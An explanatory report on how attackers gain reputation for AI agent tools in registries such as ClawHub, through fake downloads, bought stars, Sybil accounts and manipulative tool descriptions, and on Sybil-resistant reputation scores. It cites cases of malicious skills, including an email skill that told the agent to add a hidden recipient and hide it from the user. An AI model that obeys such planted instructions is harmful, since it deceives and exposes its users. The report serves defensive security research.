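# Publisher Reputation for AI Agent Tools and Attackers Who Build Trust First

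## Agent tools, the registries that list them and the attacker who waits

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task in several steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent from a simple chatbot prompt by its loop, in which the model plans a step, acts with the tools available, observes the outcome and repeats. An agent's abilities therefore depend heavily on its tools, many of which come from outsiders. An agent tool is third-party software, or a set of written instructions, that an agent can load and use. The publisher is the account, person or organisation that releases the tool and its updates. Most publishers distribute their tools through a registry, a public catalogue where people and agents find and install them.

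Users rarely read the code of everything they install, so they rely on reputation signals. A reputation signal is any information about a publisher or tool that someone uses to predict whether its next release will be safe, such as a download count, a badge or a long list of past releases. But attackers can see these signals too and work to acquire them. A patient attacker publishes a harmless tool, keeps it harmless until enough people trust it, and only then makes it malicious. This scheme is also called a long con.

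### What a tool is and what it can reach

An MCP server, one of the two main forms of agent tool, is a program that offers functions to an agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A server for sending email, for example, advertises a function with a name such as "send_email", a sentence on what it does, and a schema of the inputs it needs (recipient, subject and body). The application that runs the agent collects these advertisements from every connected server and passes them to the model along with the user's request. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) explains that the model then picks a function and fills in the inputs from this metadata alone, without seeing the code behind it. A server can therefore do more than it advertises. One email server, postmark-mcp, began copying users' messages to an outside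 address after a run of clean releases.

A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that tells an agent how to do a task. Its core is a text file named SKILL.md. A calculator skill, for example, might contain a page on when and how to do arithmetic and a short script that does the sums. In *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a real skill like this, named math-calculator, whose script also opened a connection through which an attacker could run commands on the user's computer.

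The calculator needed no clever exploit to do this, because skills run on the user's machine with the user's privileges. A script in a skill can generally open any file the user can open. *Skills registry threat models* (2026) adds that a skill inherits the permissions of the session it runs in. If the user has approved shell commands, file edits and network access, every installed skill has all three. A skill can also request secrets, such as the access key to a cloud account. Its text becomes part of the agent's instructions, so it can also change how the agent uses its other powers. Liu and colleagues describe an email skill that instructed the agent to add an attacker's address as a hidden recipient and not to mention it to the user. An MCP server may run on a computer its publisher controls, which keeps its code away from the user's files, but it still receives everything the agent sends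 to it.

This kind of authority is common. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, examined 65,175 skills listed in June 2026 on ClawHub, the public registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw. Of the skills whose text they could evaluate, 85.06% contained wording or settings that pointed to at least one of twelve privileged capabilities. Shell commands appeared in 58.08% and network access in 57.06%. The detector matched text, so these figures show what skills mention rather than what they do when they run. Still, a user who refused every skill that appeared to need a privileged capability would reject most of them.

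### From publication to update

Publishing a tool is easy. According to its early documentation, ClawHub let anyone with a GitHub account at least one week old upload a skill, a rule that OpenClaw presented as a way to slow down abuse. The registry has since added automated checks and moderation. The MCP Registry, the official catalogue of MCP servers, requires publishers to prove through GitHub or a web domain that they control their namespace (the prefix under which their servers appear). It leaves code scanning to others. So registries first use a reputation signal at upload, when they check an account's age or its control of a name.

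The tool then gets a listing. Each ClawHub listing records the owner, published versions, changelog, download, install and star signals, and security scan status, according to OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works*. Catalogues that build on the MCP Registry can add similar information. The MCP Registry's *Registry Aggregators* gives user ratings, download counts and scan results as examples.

Ranking is the second point at which a signal counts, and here a formula reads it. OpenClaw uses stars and downloads to improve ranking and visibility. Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026), in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, tested attacks against a ClawHub-style score with three parts:

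score = word match + meaning match + 0.08 × log(1 + downloads)

Downloads count logarithmically, so the first few hundred add more to a skill's score than the next ninety-nine thousand. If the logarithm is natural, a skill with 579 downloads (the average in their sample of 3,000) gains about 0.51 points over a skill with none, while a skill with 100,000 gains about 0.92. This helps newcomers, and a flaw in ClawHub's ranking once let publishers inflate their download counts. Text can also compensate for missing popularity. Saha and colleagues appended a short string of optimised words to existing skills and gave them the average download count, and the altered versions outscored the baseline in 74.14% of cases.

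Next, a person or an agent selects a tool from the results. Reputation matters most at this step, and agents sometimes have written rules for judging it. Vercel, a web-hosting company, runs the directory skills.sh and publishes find-skills, a skill that teaches agents to search it. The copy in Claude Marketplaces' *Find Skills* instructs the agent to prefer skills with at least 1,000 installs, be cautious of those with fewer than 100, trust official sources such as Microsoft over unknown authors, and be sceptical of repositories with fewer than 100 GitHub stars. If the user agrees, the agent installs the skill with a command that skips the confirmation prompts. The directory shows 4.1 million installs for find-skills itself, so these thresholds may guide many choices, and any attacker can look them up.

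Phrases like "officially verified" in a skill's description can also sway an agent's choice, even when no one has verified anything. In a second experiment, Saha and colleagues offered agents two skills that did the same thing and differed only in their descriptions. The agents picked the one with the manipulated description in 77.6% of trials on average across four models.

Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues (2025), who propose a registry of agents in *AgentHub*, accept that ratings, download counts and badges help people find reputable work at scale. But they worry that agents that install and recommend one another's choices can create feedback loops, in which an entry gains popularity because it is already popular. Human crowds do this too, but a thousand agents following the same written rule add very little independent judgement to the count.

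After installation, reputation has little effect on which tool an agent uses. For each task, the model chooses among the installed MCP functions by their metadata, without seeing download counts or publisher history. Its call may not even reach the intended publisher. *When Tool Names Are Not Identities* (2026) points out that MCP requires function names to be unique within one server but has no mandatory way to tie a name to a provider across servers.

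Updates matter more to an attacker who builds trust first. According to OpenClaw's *ClawHub CLI*, ClawHub's command-line program can update every installed skill without asking for input, and Vercel's *skills* offers a similar command. *Skills registry threat models* describes automatic updates at the next launch as common, and finds that they rarely prompt the user again, even when the new version requires a new secret. Most skill registries also make a new version available as soon as its publisher releases it. Some tools can change without a new version by fetching new instructions from a web page that the publisher controls. In practice, a user checks the signals once, for one version, and then trusts every later version on that basis.

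### Three families of signal

It helps to sort the signals by the question that people use them to answer.

| Family | Examples | Question it is taken to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity | Downloads, installs, stars, ratings, comments | Have many others used this tool without trouble? |
| Verification | Badges, proof of control over a name, scan results | Is the publisher who it appears to be, and has someone checked this tool? |
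| Track record | Account age, number of releases, absence of known harm | Has this publisher behaved well so far? |

A verification badge is a statement by a registry's operators that they have checked something about a publisher or a tool. That could be anything from an email address to the code itself.

All three questions concern the past or the present, but the person installing a tool also needs to know about future releases. They have to infer that a publisher who has behaved well will probably continue to do so. That inference is reasonable for most publishers, but a patient attacker can succeed if it is wrong just once.

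On ClawHub, the evidence for the inference is usually thin. Xiong and Zhang found that 77.86% of listings had neither a star nor a comment, that the median listing had 515 downloads, and that only 41.32% had more than one version. The most-downloaded tenth of skills accounted for 46.93% of all downloads. Even high version counts are hard to interpret. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) reports that, among heavily updated software-engineering skills inspected by hand, some histories reflected real development and others were repeated releases with no substantive change. A few stars and a second version would put an attacker's skill ahead of most listings.

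### The steps of a long con

The attacker first needs an account that can publish. Where accounts are easy to get, one person can hold dozens. Accounts that one party controls and presents as independent people are called Sybil identities. The attacker can use some to publish tools and others to download, star and praise those tools. Easy access to accounts also weakens punishment, since a banned attacker can come back under another name.

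The attacker then gains trust and reach, which are easy to confuse. Trust is the belief that the tool is safe, and reach is the number of users or agents that an attack can affect. A well-known company's new tool may be widely trusted but have few users, while a tool near the top of a leaderboard may have many users even though hardly anyone has examined it. The patient attacker wants both trust and reach, and publishing a useful tool is a good way to get them.

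The strike is the moment when the attacker makes the trusted tool do harm, typically by releasing an update. The detection lag is the time between the strike and its discovery. Damage grows with reach and the lag, though not always in proportion, because an attacker who steals passwords in the first hour keeps them after the registry removes the tool. Finally, the attacker leaves with the proceeds or starts again under a new identity.

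An attacker can fake, earn, buy or steal a reputation. A faked reputation consists of false signals, such as downloads by scripts or praise from Sybil identities. An earned reputation reflects real users and clean past releases, but the prediction that later releases will also be clean is wrong. A bought reputation comes from an honest publisher who sold the tool or the account, and a stolen one comes from a publisher who lost control of a password or a publishing key. In both cases, the record describes the original publisher's conduct. Better counting can expose a faked reputation, and notice of a change of owner can expose a sale, but neither helps against a reputation that the attacker earned.

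### The attacker who does not wait

Most known attacks on skill registries have been much less subtle, with the attacker opening an account, uploading malware at once and hoping for victims before someone notices. The study by Liu and colleagues gives the best indication of how common this is. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from two community registries, 25,187 from skills.rest and 73,193 from skillsmp.com. Automated analysis of the text and scripts flagged 4,287 as suspicious. The researchers ran each of these in an isolated environment stocked with fake credentials, and 762 did something that warranted a closer look. Two reviewers independently examined those and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the collection.

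That figure is a lower bound. Each test run lasted at most 60 seconds, and when the researchers rechecked 413 of the unconfirmed candidates, 1.9% turned out to be attacks they had missed. At that rate, the full set of 4,130 unconfirmed candidates would include roughly 80 more malicious skills. Another 93.2% of the rechecked sample contained dormant triggers, code that had not activated during the test. Dormant code does not prove malice, but it leaves the true total quite uncertain. The count would also miss an attacker who is still waiting to strike, because the tool would still be harmless.

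One actor produced 54.1% of the confirmed cases, using a single template to make 85 skills that each impersonated a different brand. Malicious publishing was also concentrated on ClawHub, where two accounts had published 569 of the 703 malicious skills that *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected. Over 86% of the 703 offered an apparently harmless task but required the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first.

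Reputation is a decent filter against attackers like these. An upload from a new account starts with no installs or stars, so the thresholds in find-skills would steer an agent away from it. Requiring publishers to prove they control a name would stop some of the brand impersonation. When one skill from an account proves malicious, it is reasonable to suspect the account's other skills, and because authorship is so concentrated, that suspicion would cover most of the malicious skills. Registries also respond to reports, and 147 of the 157 skills were gone within 30 days of disclosure.

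The filter does not stop every attack, however. Liu and colleagues note that users could not tell these skills from benign ones during the roughly three months before disclosure. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five more malicious skills available on ClawHub between February and May 2026, after the registry had introduced automated screening. One hid its payload in a file padded to 22 megabytes, which many scanners skip as too large. In these cases, either a filter that would have worked was not applied or the scanning failed. They do not show how well the filter works against an attacker who waits long enough to pass it honestly.

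### Two decisions that rest on reputation

A user or agent choosing a tool often has only a short list of options and little information beyond the listing page. A registry's operators have to decide how closely to check each publisher. They have better information, including user reports, download logs and each author's history, but far more to check. ClawHub grew from 33,399 listings to 65,175 in 91 days, and Xiong and Zhang observe that such growth lowers the share of listings that can be inspected thoroughly on a fixed review budget. Automated scanning does not remove the need for judgment, since ClawHub's three scanners disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all of them covered. This pressure makes it tempting for operators to check publishers with good records less closely.

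A user who chooses a bad tool puts their own files and accounts at risk, while registry operators who relax their checks on a popular publisher expose everyone who has installed that publisher's tools. The same signal can therefore call for opposite responses. If a tool has 100,000 installs, a user comparing it with another unfamiliar tool has some reason to prefer it, but the registry has reason to inspect its next update more carefully, because an attack through the tool would reach 100,000 installations.

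## Download counts, stars and ratings

A registry normally adds one to a tool's download count when its servers send out the tool's files, and one to the star count when a signed-in account presses a button. A rating is the average of the scores that accounts submit. To raise one of these numbers, an attacker has to cause the events behind it, and some events are much easier to cause than others.

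### What adds one to a count

The rules that ClawHub meant to apply in early 2026 are visible in its public code. According to *Hijacking trust*, a report by the identity-security company Silverfort, ClawHub blocked users and IP addresses that sent too many requests, and ignored repeat downloads of the same skill by the same user or address within the same hour. One machine that fetched a skill every hour could therefore add 24 downloads a day without breaking these rules.

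Download counts can also exceed the number of users without any deceit. Software teams often test their code on continuous-integration machines, which start from a clean state after every change and download everything again. People reinstall tools on new laptops, and mirrors copy whole registries. When one package depends on ten others, installing it can add a download to all eleven. A skill can have a similar effect if it includes instructions for the agent to install a second skill. A package with 100,000 downloads might therefore have 50,000 users or 500.

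Some downloads involve no user. For *Download pumping*, the security company Tenable published test packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, and released new versions of one of them with only the version number changed. Each of these empty releases was downloaded 135.55 times on average. Adding a script that runs during installation raised the average only slightly, to 141.91, although Tenable had suspected that security scanners accounted for much of the automatic traffic and would download such packages more often. At the lower rate, about 74 empty releases would give a package 10,000 downloads and also lengthen its track record.

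Stars are harder to produce by accident than downloads because each one needs an account. But an account holder can star a tool without installing it, and many people use stars as bookmarks. Directories also show different numbers. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), a security study of 6,309 skill listings, had to analyse popularity separately for its two marketplaces because skillsmp shows stars and ClawHub shows downloads. An instruction to "prefer popular skills" therefore selects for stars on skillsmp and downloads on ClawHub.

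Ratings carry more information, since a user can give a low score to a tool that failed. But they are scarce (most ClawHub listings have neither a star nor a comment), and one new score can easily move an average based on only a few. If ten users have given a tool an average of 4.0, one more five-star rating raises it to 4.09. Most of the scores may also be for versions that nobody runs any more.

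### The ClawHub counter in March 2026

ClawHub's download counter had problems before Silverfort looked at it. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security researcher, told the news site The Stack that he had pushed a skill containing a backdoor past 4,000 downloads when the registry was still called ClawdHub. The skill became the registry's most downloaded. He found no limit on the rate of requests and no check for repeat downloads by the same person.

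By March 2026 the registry applied limits and a duplicate check to downloads, but only on the normal route to the counter. Silverfort found a second route, which the developers had apparently intended for the registry's own servers but had left open to everyone. This route had no limits, duplicate check or identity check, so anyone who knew a skill's name could add as many downloads to it as they liked.

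To test the effect of false downloads, Silverfort built a skill that connected an agent to Outlook for managing email and meetings. A function presented as routine telemetry sent the user's name and the machine's domain name to Silverfort's server. The company chose this payload because it did little harm, but the same code could have collected passwords or access keys. Silverfort then sent more than 20,000 false download requests. ClawHub ranked skills with more downloads higher in its search results, so the test skill reached the top of its category within minutes.

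Over the next six days, Silverfort's server recorded about 3,900 runs of the skill from more than 50 cities, including runs at several public companies. Silverfort reported the flaw on 16 March 2026 to the ClawHub team, which deployed a fix in under 24 hours.

The figure of 3,900 is a count of runs, so like a download count, it can include the same user many times. A user whose agent checked the calendar five times a day would add five runs a day. Silverfort also had no comparison skill with an accurate download count, so the test cannot separate the effect of the false downloads from the appeal of a useful Outlook tool. Still, a new skill from an unknown publisher would have been unlikely to reach companies in 50 cities within a week from the bottom of the list.

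The company also asked an OpenClaw agent to find a skill for email and calendar tasks. The agent picked the test skill and explained that it had the highest score. Agents that search ClawHub from the command line receive each skill's name, summary and score. Because downloads count toward that score, false downloads could influence the agent even if it never saw the download count.

How much they influenced it is less clear, because Silverfort describes one request rather than a series of trials. The ClawHub-style formula that Saha and colleagues tested gives a rough idea. With a natural logarithm, 20,000 downloads add 0.79 points to a skill's score, and the median listing's 515 downloads add 0.50. A gap of 0.29 can decide between two skills that match the query about equally well, but it would not make up for a poor match. When a person looks at a list sorted by downloads, nothing reduces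 the effect of a higher count in this way.

The repair restored the intended checks, which limit how quickly one address can add to a count but do not verify that different addresses belong to different people. Real malware has reached similar numbers. JFrog's *Anatomy of a Deception* describes omnicogg, a malicious ClawHub skill with more than 5,000 downloads in less than three weeks, about ten times as many as the median listing. From the count alone, a user reading the listing could not tell how many of those downloads came from victims and how many came from scanners or the attacker's own scripts.

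### The price of a star

An attacker who cannot find a flaw in the counter can pay for the events it counts. The best measurements of this practice are for GitHub, where many publishers of agent tools keep their code. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) analysed public activity records from July 2019 to December 2024, including 326 million stars.

The StarScout detector looks for two patterns. One is a throwaway account that stars a single repository, does almost nothing else and then becomes inactive. The other is a lockstep group, a set of accounts that repeatedly star the same repositories at about the same time. A group must include at least 50 accounts and 10 repositories, and each repository must have received stars from at least 25 of those accounts within 30 days. Sellers find the lockstep pattern hard to avoid because they reuse accounts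 and promise delivery by a deadline.

StarScout flagged 6.0 million stars as suspected fakes. The researchers then kept only repositories where suspected fakes made up more than half of the stars in at least one month, numbered more than 50 in that month, and made up more than a tenth of the repository's all-time total. That left 18,617 repositories, 301,000 accounts and 3.81 million stars. The paper's title uses the 6.0 million figure, but the 3.81 million figure is better evidence of fake star campaigns, because sellers' accounts also star well-known projects to look normal.

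No one can tell whether a star is fake by inspecting it, so the team tested the detector indirectly. The detector found 81% of the repositories and 76% of the accounts in a known network that promoted malware. By January 2025, 90% of the repositories in suspected campaigns had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample of repositories with at least 50 stars. These results support the detector's accuracy for crude campaigns but are weaker evidence that it catches careful buyers. The method also excludes any repository with fewer than 50 suspected fake stars.

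Fake-star campaigns grew quickly in 2024. In July, 16.66% of the repositories that received at least 50 stars had a suspected campaign. That month, He and colleagues found sellers charging between $0.10 and $2.00 a star, with promised delivery times ranging from immediate to 30 days. At the lowest price, a publisher could have reached the 100-star threshold in Vercel's find-skills for $10. Prices may have changed since, but only a large increase would deter someone hoping to steal cloud credentials.

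Purchased stars seem to be a poor way to build an audience of developers, perhaps because developers notice when a project with 2,000 stars has no discussions and no outside contributors. He and colleagues modelled how the stars a repository gained in one month related to those it gained later. A 1% increase in fake stars was associated with 0.07% more real stars the following month, 0.03% more the month after that, and slightly fewer from then on. A 1% increase in real stars was associated with 0.36% more real stars the following month, about five times the effect of fake ones. Only 78 of the 18,617 repositories reached GitHub's Trending page, and only 229 had a package in a registry. These are correlations, and maintainers who buy stars may also be worse at building projects that people want.

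An agent that follows a written threshold, such as 100 stars, may check only the number, so stars that would never persuade a developer can still help a tool pass.

About 84% of the repositories in these campaigns were active for less than ten days, and the deleted ones often had names advertising pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. One repository, however, initially looked like a machine-learning project, collected 197 suspected fake stars, and gained a link to malware only six months after its creation. A year later, 175 of those stars were still there. A faked reputation can therefore help attackers who wait as well as those who act quickly, provided that the platform does not remove the stars in the meantime.

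App stores have a similar market. O'Reilly listed inflated app downloads on Google Play and fake Amazon reviews among the signals that criminals have gamed for years. Some advertising services pay phone users small rewards to install an app and open it. These installs come from real people's phones, so a check for duplicate devices will not remove them. The users have no interest in the app, but the download count does not show this.

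### How agents respond to popularity

An attacker may not need to manipulate the download count, because a publisher can write a popularity claim into a tool's description. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, tested how well this works. They took requests from a standard benchmark and gave the model two tools that did the same thing, one with its original description and one with an extra sentence. Each pair appeared in both orders because order alone had a large effect. When the descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first tool in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%.

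When the extra sentence was "Trusted by over 100,000 users worldwide", GPT-4.1 correctly used the edited tool in 57.9% of cases and the original in 45.0%, a ratio of 1.29 to 1. (The model could call both tools, so the percentages can total more than 100%.) The size of the claim hardly mattered. Claiming 10,000 users gave a ratio of 1.25, and claiming ten million gave 1.27. Claiming 1,000 GitHub stars gave 1.18, and claiming 100,000 gave 1.16. None of these numbers affected the choices of Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model. If other models behave like GPT-4.1, an attacker gains little by exaggerating and can use a modest, more believable figure.

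Other statements worked much better, and none of them had to be true. Saying that the function was actively maintained gave a ratio of 4.28 with GPT-4.1, so this model responded more to a claim about the publisher's conduct than to one about popularity. Describing the tool as the most effective for its purpose and adding that it should be called whenever possible gave 7.48.

GPT-4.1 dates from early 2025, and newer models show the same weakness to varying degrees. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) ran a preregistered study (the hypotheses and analysis were fixed before the data came in) on two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. Describing a tool as popular among developers raised its selection rate by 18 percentage points for nano and 16 for mini. A superlative such as "world-class" added 31 and 39 points. Four kinds of praise together added 44 and 43 points.

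The combined effect persisted, at 35 and 31 points, when Wang repeated the test on subject areas kept aside until the end. A single kind of praise had no statistically significant effect there, although that smaller test could have missed effects below about 16 points. In a separate exploratory experiment, a popularity claim moved Claude Sonnet 4.6 by only one point. A publisher who writes "popular" in a description can therefore expect to sway some agents but not others.

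*BiasBusters* (2025) seems to contradict this. It found that the match in meaning between a request and a tool's description best predicted which tool a model chose, and that promotional wording had little consistent influence. But that analysis correlated features with selection across tools that differed in many ways, while Wang and Faghih's team held everything else equal. Popularity and praise probably act as tie-breakers. Wang's results fit this reading, since praise never led either small model to choose a weather tool that did not cover the right country. Praise did mislead them when a tool's numerical limit was too small for the task, such as a 5-megabyte cap for a 300-megabyte file. Across four such tasks, it raised how often nano chose the inadequate tool from 16% to 51%.

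A tie-breaker is all that a patient attacker needs, because before the strike their tool competes with honest tools of about the same quality.

A high count may get a tool installed, but small details of its interface can decide whether an agent uses it, and can matter at least as much as praise. In tests on five models in August and September 2026, *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* found that renaming an email tool's recipient field from "to" to "recipient_id" cut its share of selections to between 1% and 10% when models chose between two tools.

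The best evidence on platform ratings and badges comes from shopping. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online store for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* that showed eight products in two rows of four. They generated 500 versions of the page for each of eight product categories, randomly changing the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash then chose one product to buy.

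The researchers fitted a standard model of choice, in which each product has a score U that adds up the effects of its features:

chance of choosing product j = exp(U<sub>j</sub>) / sum of exp(U) over all eight products

For Claude Sonnet 4, each additional rating star added 4.913 to the score, so a tenth of a star added 0.49 and multiplied the odds of a purchase by about 1.6. The table applies the fitted model to a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time. Allouah and colleagues report most of the table's values directly, and the values for reviews follow from their coefficients.

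| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

The experimenters assigned the badge at random, so it carried no information about quality, yet it had a large effect. The agents could not tell that the assignment was random, and on a real store some trust in the platform's endorsement would be sensible. The agents' response to small rating differences is more worrying for tool registries, where one false review can move an average by a tenth of a star.

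Position also affected the agents' choices. Claude Sonnet 4 was about five times as likely to choose a product in the middle of the top row as the same product in the bottom right corner. Any registry that sorts by popularity therefore gives popular tools an advantage beyond the count itself. Telling the agents to ignore position did not remove the effect, and both position and badges still mattered when the agents received a plain text list instead of a web page.

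Fake badges can also influence agents. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) describes a case in which DeepSeek-R1 first chose the best of several products based on its construction and thermal properties. After the researchers inserted phrases such as "Amazon's Choice" into the entry for a worse product, the model chose that one instead. This is a single example, but it shows why badges are hard to rely on when the model receives the publisher's text and the platform's label through the same channel.

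These experiments each examine a single choice, so they leave out the feedback loop that worried Pautsch and colleagues. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, studied that loop with 48 newly generated songs. Each agent picked four songs by title, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some groups saw no information about earlier agents. Others saw a running count of recommendations, in some cases with the songs sorted by that count. The team ran 12,960 agents on each of 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For each condition that showed a count, they ran eight separate groups, all starting from zero.

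When agents could see the counts, every model's recommendations moved away from what its agents chose independently. On the researchers' measure, the average shift across models was about nine times the human figure when songs appeared in random order, and four times when they were sorted by popularity. The human figures come from an older experiment in which people listened to and downloaded real songs, so the comparison is rough. In the sorted lists, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to agents who had seen no counts did, for all 13 models.

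Hashemi and colleagues studied song choices rather than software installs, and they planted no false recommendations. Even so, an attacker with 30 Sybil identities could plausibly have more effect by using them on a tool's first day than by adding thousands of downloads later. More capable models herded less, and GPT-5's herding was close to the human level when songs were sorted by popularity. The problem may therefore shrink as models improve, although people herd too.

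Faghih and colleagues do not expect better models to be enough, because a tool's description need not match what the tool does. They suggest giving agents a record of how each tool has behaved in use, collected from other agents. Such a record would be more informative than stars, but whoever collects it must still verify that the reports come from independent parties. Fake feedback has already appeared under ERC-8004, a blockchain standard for agents' identities and feedback.

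### What an honest count shows

If a registry solved all these problems and its count were exactly the number of people who use a tool, a high count would be good evidence that the tool had been run on many machines. Some of those users would probably have complained if it had immediately crashed or deleted files. The registry would also have fewer crude attacks near the top of its rankings.

There is some evidence of this last effect. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) found almost no critical security problems among the 100 most popular skills on skills.sh, while its detectors raised critical findings for up to 10.9% of skills across ClawHub. According to the study, the comparison is difficult because it covered only the most popular skills on skills.sh but all of ClawHub. The difference could be due to the registries rather than to popularity. Up to 9%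 of the popular skills also had weaknesses that an outsider could exploit, such as careless handling of passwords, so a popular tool can endanger its users even if its publisher is honest.

The usual argument for trusting popular tools is that more users mean more people reading the code. If each user independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reading the code carefully, the chance that at least one of n users has done so is 1 − 0.999<sup>n</sup>. This is 99% for 5,000 users but 39% for 500, so it makes a large difference whether 5,000 downloads came from 5,000 people. The true fraction of readers is unknown and may be much lower for agent tools, which an agent can install without its user opening any files. Silverfort's skill ran about 3,900 times, and the company mentions no user who noticed what it was sending.

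An update also leaves a tool with most of its users before anyone has carefully read the new code, so widely used tools are better targets. Malicious code takes about as much work to write for 100 users as for 100,000, but the larger group holds far more passwords and access keys. Popular tools also get more scrutiny, which offsets some of that advantage. *Beyond Maliciousness* excluded the most popular skills from its sample because they were already under scrutiny, and unused ones because they expose nobody. An attacker using the same reasoning might prefer a tool with a few thousand users and no regular reviewers. The counts are public, so an attacker who would rather buy or steal a reputation than build one can use them to choose which publisher to approach.

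## Reputation scores designed to resist fake identities

Fake downloads, stars and ratings work because one attacker can appear to be many people. Computer scientists have spent more than twenty years looking for reputation scores that an attacker cannot inflate by creating extra accounts. They have proved that the simplest kinds of score all fail to prevent this, and have found others that do prevent it but give newcomers little or no credit.

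### Why one party can appear as many

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) considers a network whose participants know one another only through messages. An honest participant hears from two identities and wants to know whether they belong to different parties. Without a trusted authority, the participant can test this directly only by demanding something that one party could not supply alone, such as solutions to two hard computing puzzles at the same time.

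This test measures computing power, not the number of people. The puzzles must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so an attacker with 50 times that participant's computing power can pass as 50 parties. The honest participant must also test every identity at once. Otherwise the attacker can reuse the same machine for each test and present any number of identities. Letting accepted identities vouch for new ones does not solve the problem, because if three vouchers are enough, an attacker with three accepted identities can vouch for as many others as they like.

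ClawHub's early rule that a publisher's GitHub account must be at least a week old has a similar weakness. An attacker who opens a thousand accounts on the same afternoon can use them all a week later, having waited no longer than for one account. A fee of $10 per account would instead rise with the number of accounts, to $10,000 for a thousand.

A trusted authority could stop the attack by checking that each account belongs to a different person. Registries that accept GitHub accounts rely on an outside authority, but fake-star campaigns on GitHub show that separate accounts don't always belong to separate people. Douceur also points out that an outside identity provider may change its system for unrelated reasons and unintentionally weaken the protection.

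### Scores that treat all accounts alike

If a registry cannot prevent fake accounts, it might still try to calculate a score that ignores them. Researchers usually picture accounts as points and each endorsement as an arrow from one account to another. A score is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of arrows, not on the identity of any account. A count of endorsements is symmetric, and so is PageRank, Google's original method of ranking web pages by the links between them.

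Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric score, meaning one that depends only on the pattern of endorsements, can be Sybil-proof. Suppose a registry has 500 accounts and the most trusted publisher is T. An attacker can open 500 new accounts and copy every endorsement among them, so that if account 12 endorses account 40, fake account 12 endorses fake account 40. One of the fake accounts then occupies the same position in the copy as T does in the original, so it must get the same score as T, even though no honest account has endorsed it.

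The lecture notes *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016) give a stronger version of the theorem, in which every symmetric ranking can be manipulated even if each attacker can add only one extra account.

These theorems apply to scores calculated from endorsements alone. A registry's staff could use other evidence, such as 500 accounts appearing on the same day, to identify and remove fake accounts, but a patient attacker could open the accounts gradually.

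### Counting trust along paths

The way around the theorem is to give up symmetry and calculate trust from one person's point of view. Suppose Ana wants to assess two publishers, P and X. She trusts two developers, Ben and Chloe, to different degrees, and they trust others. Each link has a capacity, the most trust that can pass along it.

| From | To | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ben | 5 |
| Ana | Chloe | 3 |
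| Ben | Publisher P | 4 |
| Chloe | Publisher P | 3 |
| Ben | The attacker's main account | 1 |
| The attacker's main account | Each of 1,000 fake accounts | 100 |
| Each fake account | Publisher X | 100 |

A path can carry only as much as its lowest-capacity link. The path from Ana through Ben to P carries 4, and the path through Chloe carries 3, so P's score is 7. Publisher X has a thousand endorsers, compared with P's two, but every path from Ana to X passes through the link from Ben to the attacker's main account. That link carries 1, so X's score is 1. Adding another 99,000 fake accounts would not raise it, because every path through them would also have to pass through that link.

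This calculation is called maximum flow. The trust that reaches an attacker's accounts cannot exceed the total capacity of the links from honest people to those accounts. An attacker who wants a higher score has to persuade someone like Ben or Chloe to trust them more, which takes more work than writing a script to open accounts.

Maximum flow prevents an attacker from raising their own score with fake accounts, but the attacker can still overtake a rival in the ranking by cutting off trust that reaches the rival through them. Loiseau notes that another method, PathRank, prevents both attacks. PathRank scores each account by its distance from the starting point, so any account that depends on the attacker's links is already further away than the attacker and ranks lower.

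Both methods have drawbacks for honest people. A skilled publisher whom nobody in Ana's network knows gets a score of zero, the same as a fraud. Ben might also be careless and trust the attacker with 4 instead of 1. And because Ana's scores may differ from her neighbour's, a registry cannot just show one score on each listing. It could calculate every score from a fixed group of trusted reviewers, but attackers would then know whom to deceive.

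### Limiting raters by their past usefulness

Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami's influence limiter, published in 2007, takes a different approach and limits raters according to how much their earlier ratings helped. Applied to tools, the system would estimate the probability that a user will find a tool satisfactory, and each new rating would adjust that estimate. How far it moves depends on the rater's reputation, R:

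new estimate = (1 − β) × old estimate + β × rater's estimate

Here β is R or 1, whichever is smaller. The user later reports whether the tool was satisfactory (1) or not (0). The error of an estimate is the square of its distance from that outcome, and the rater's reputation then changes by

β × (error of the old estimate − error of the rater's estimate)

Suppose the old estimate is 0.5, and a new rater with a reputation of 0.01 gives an estimate of 1. The new estimate is only 0.505. If the tool proves unsatisfactory, the old estimate had an error of 0.25 and the rater's had an error of 1, so the rater loses 0.0075 and has 0.0025 left.

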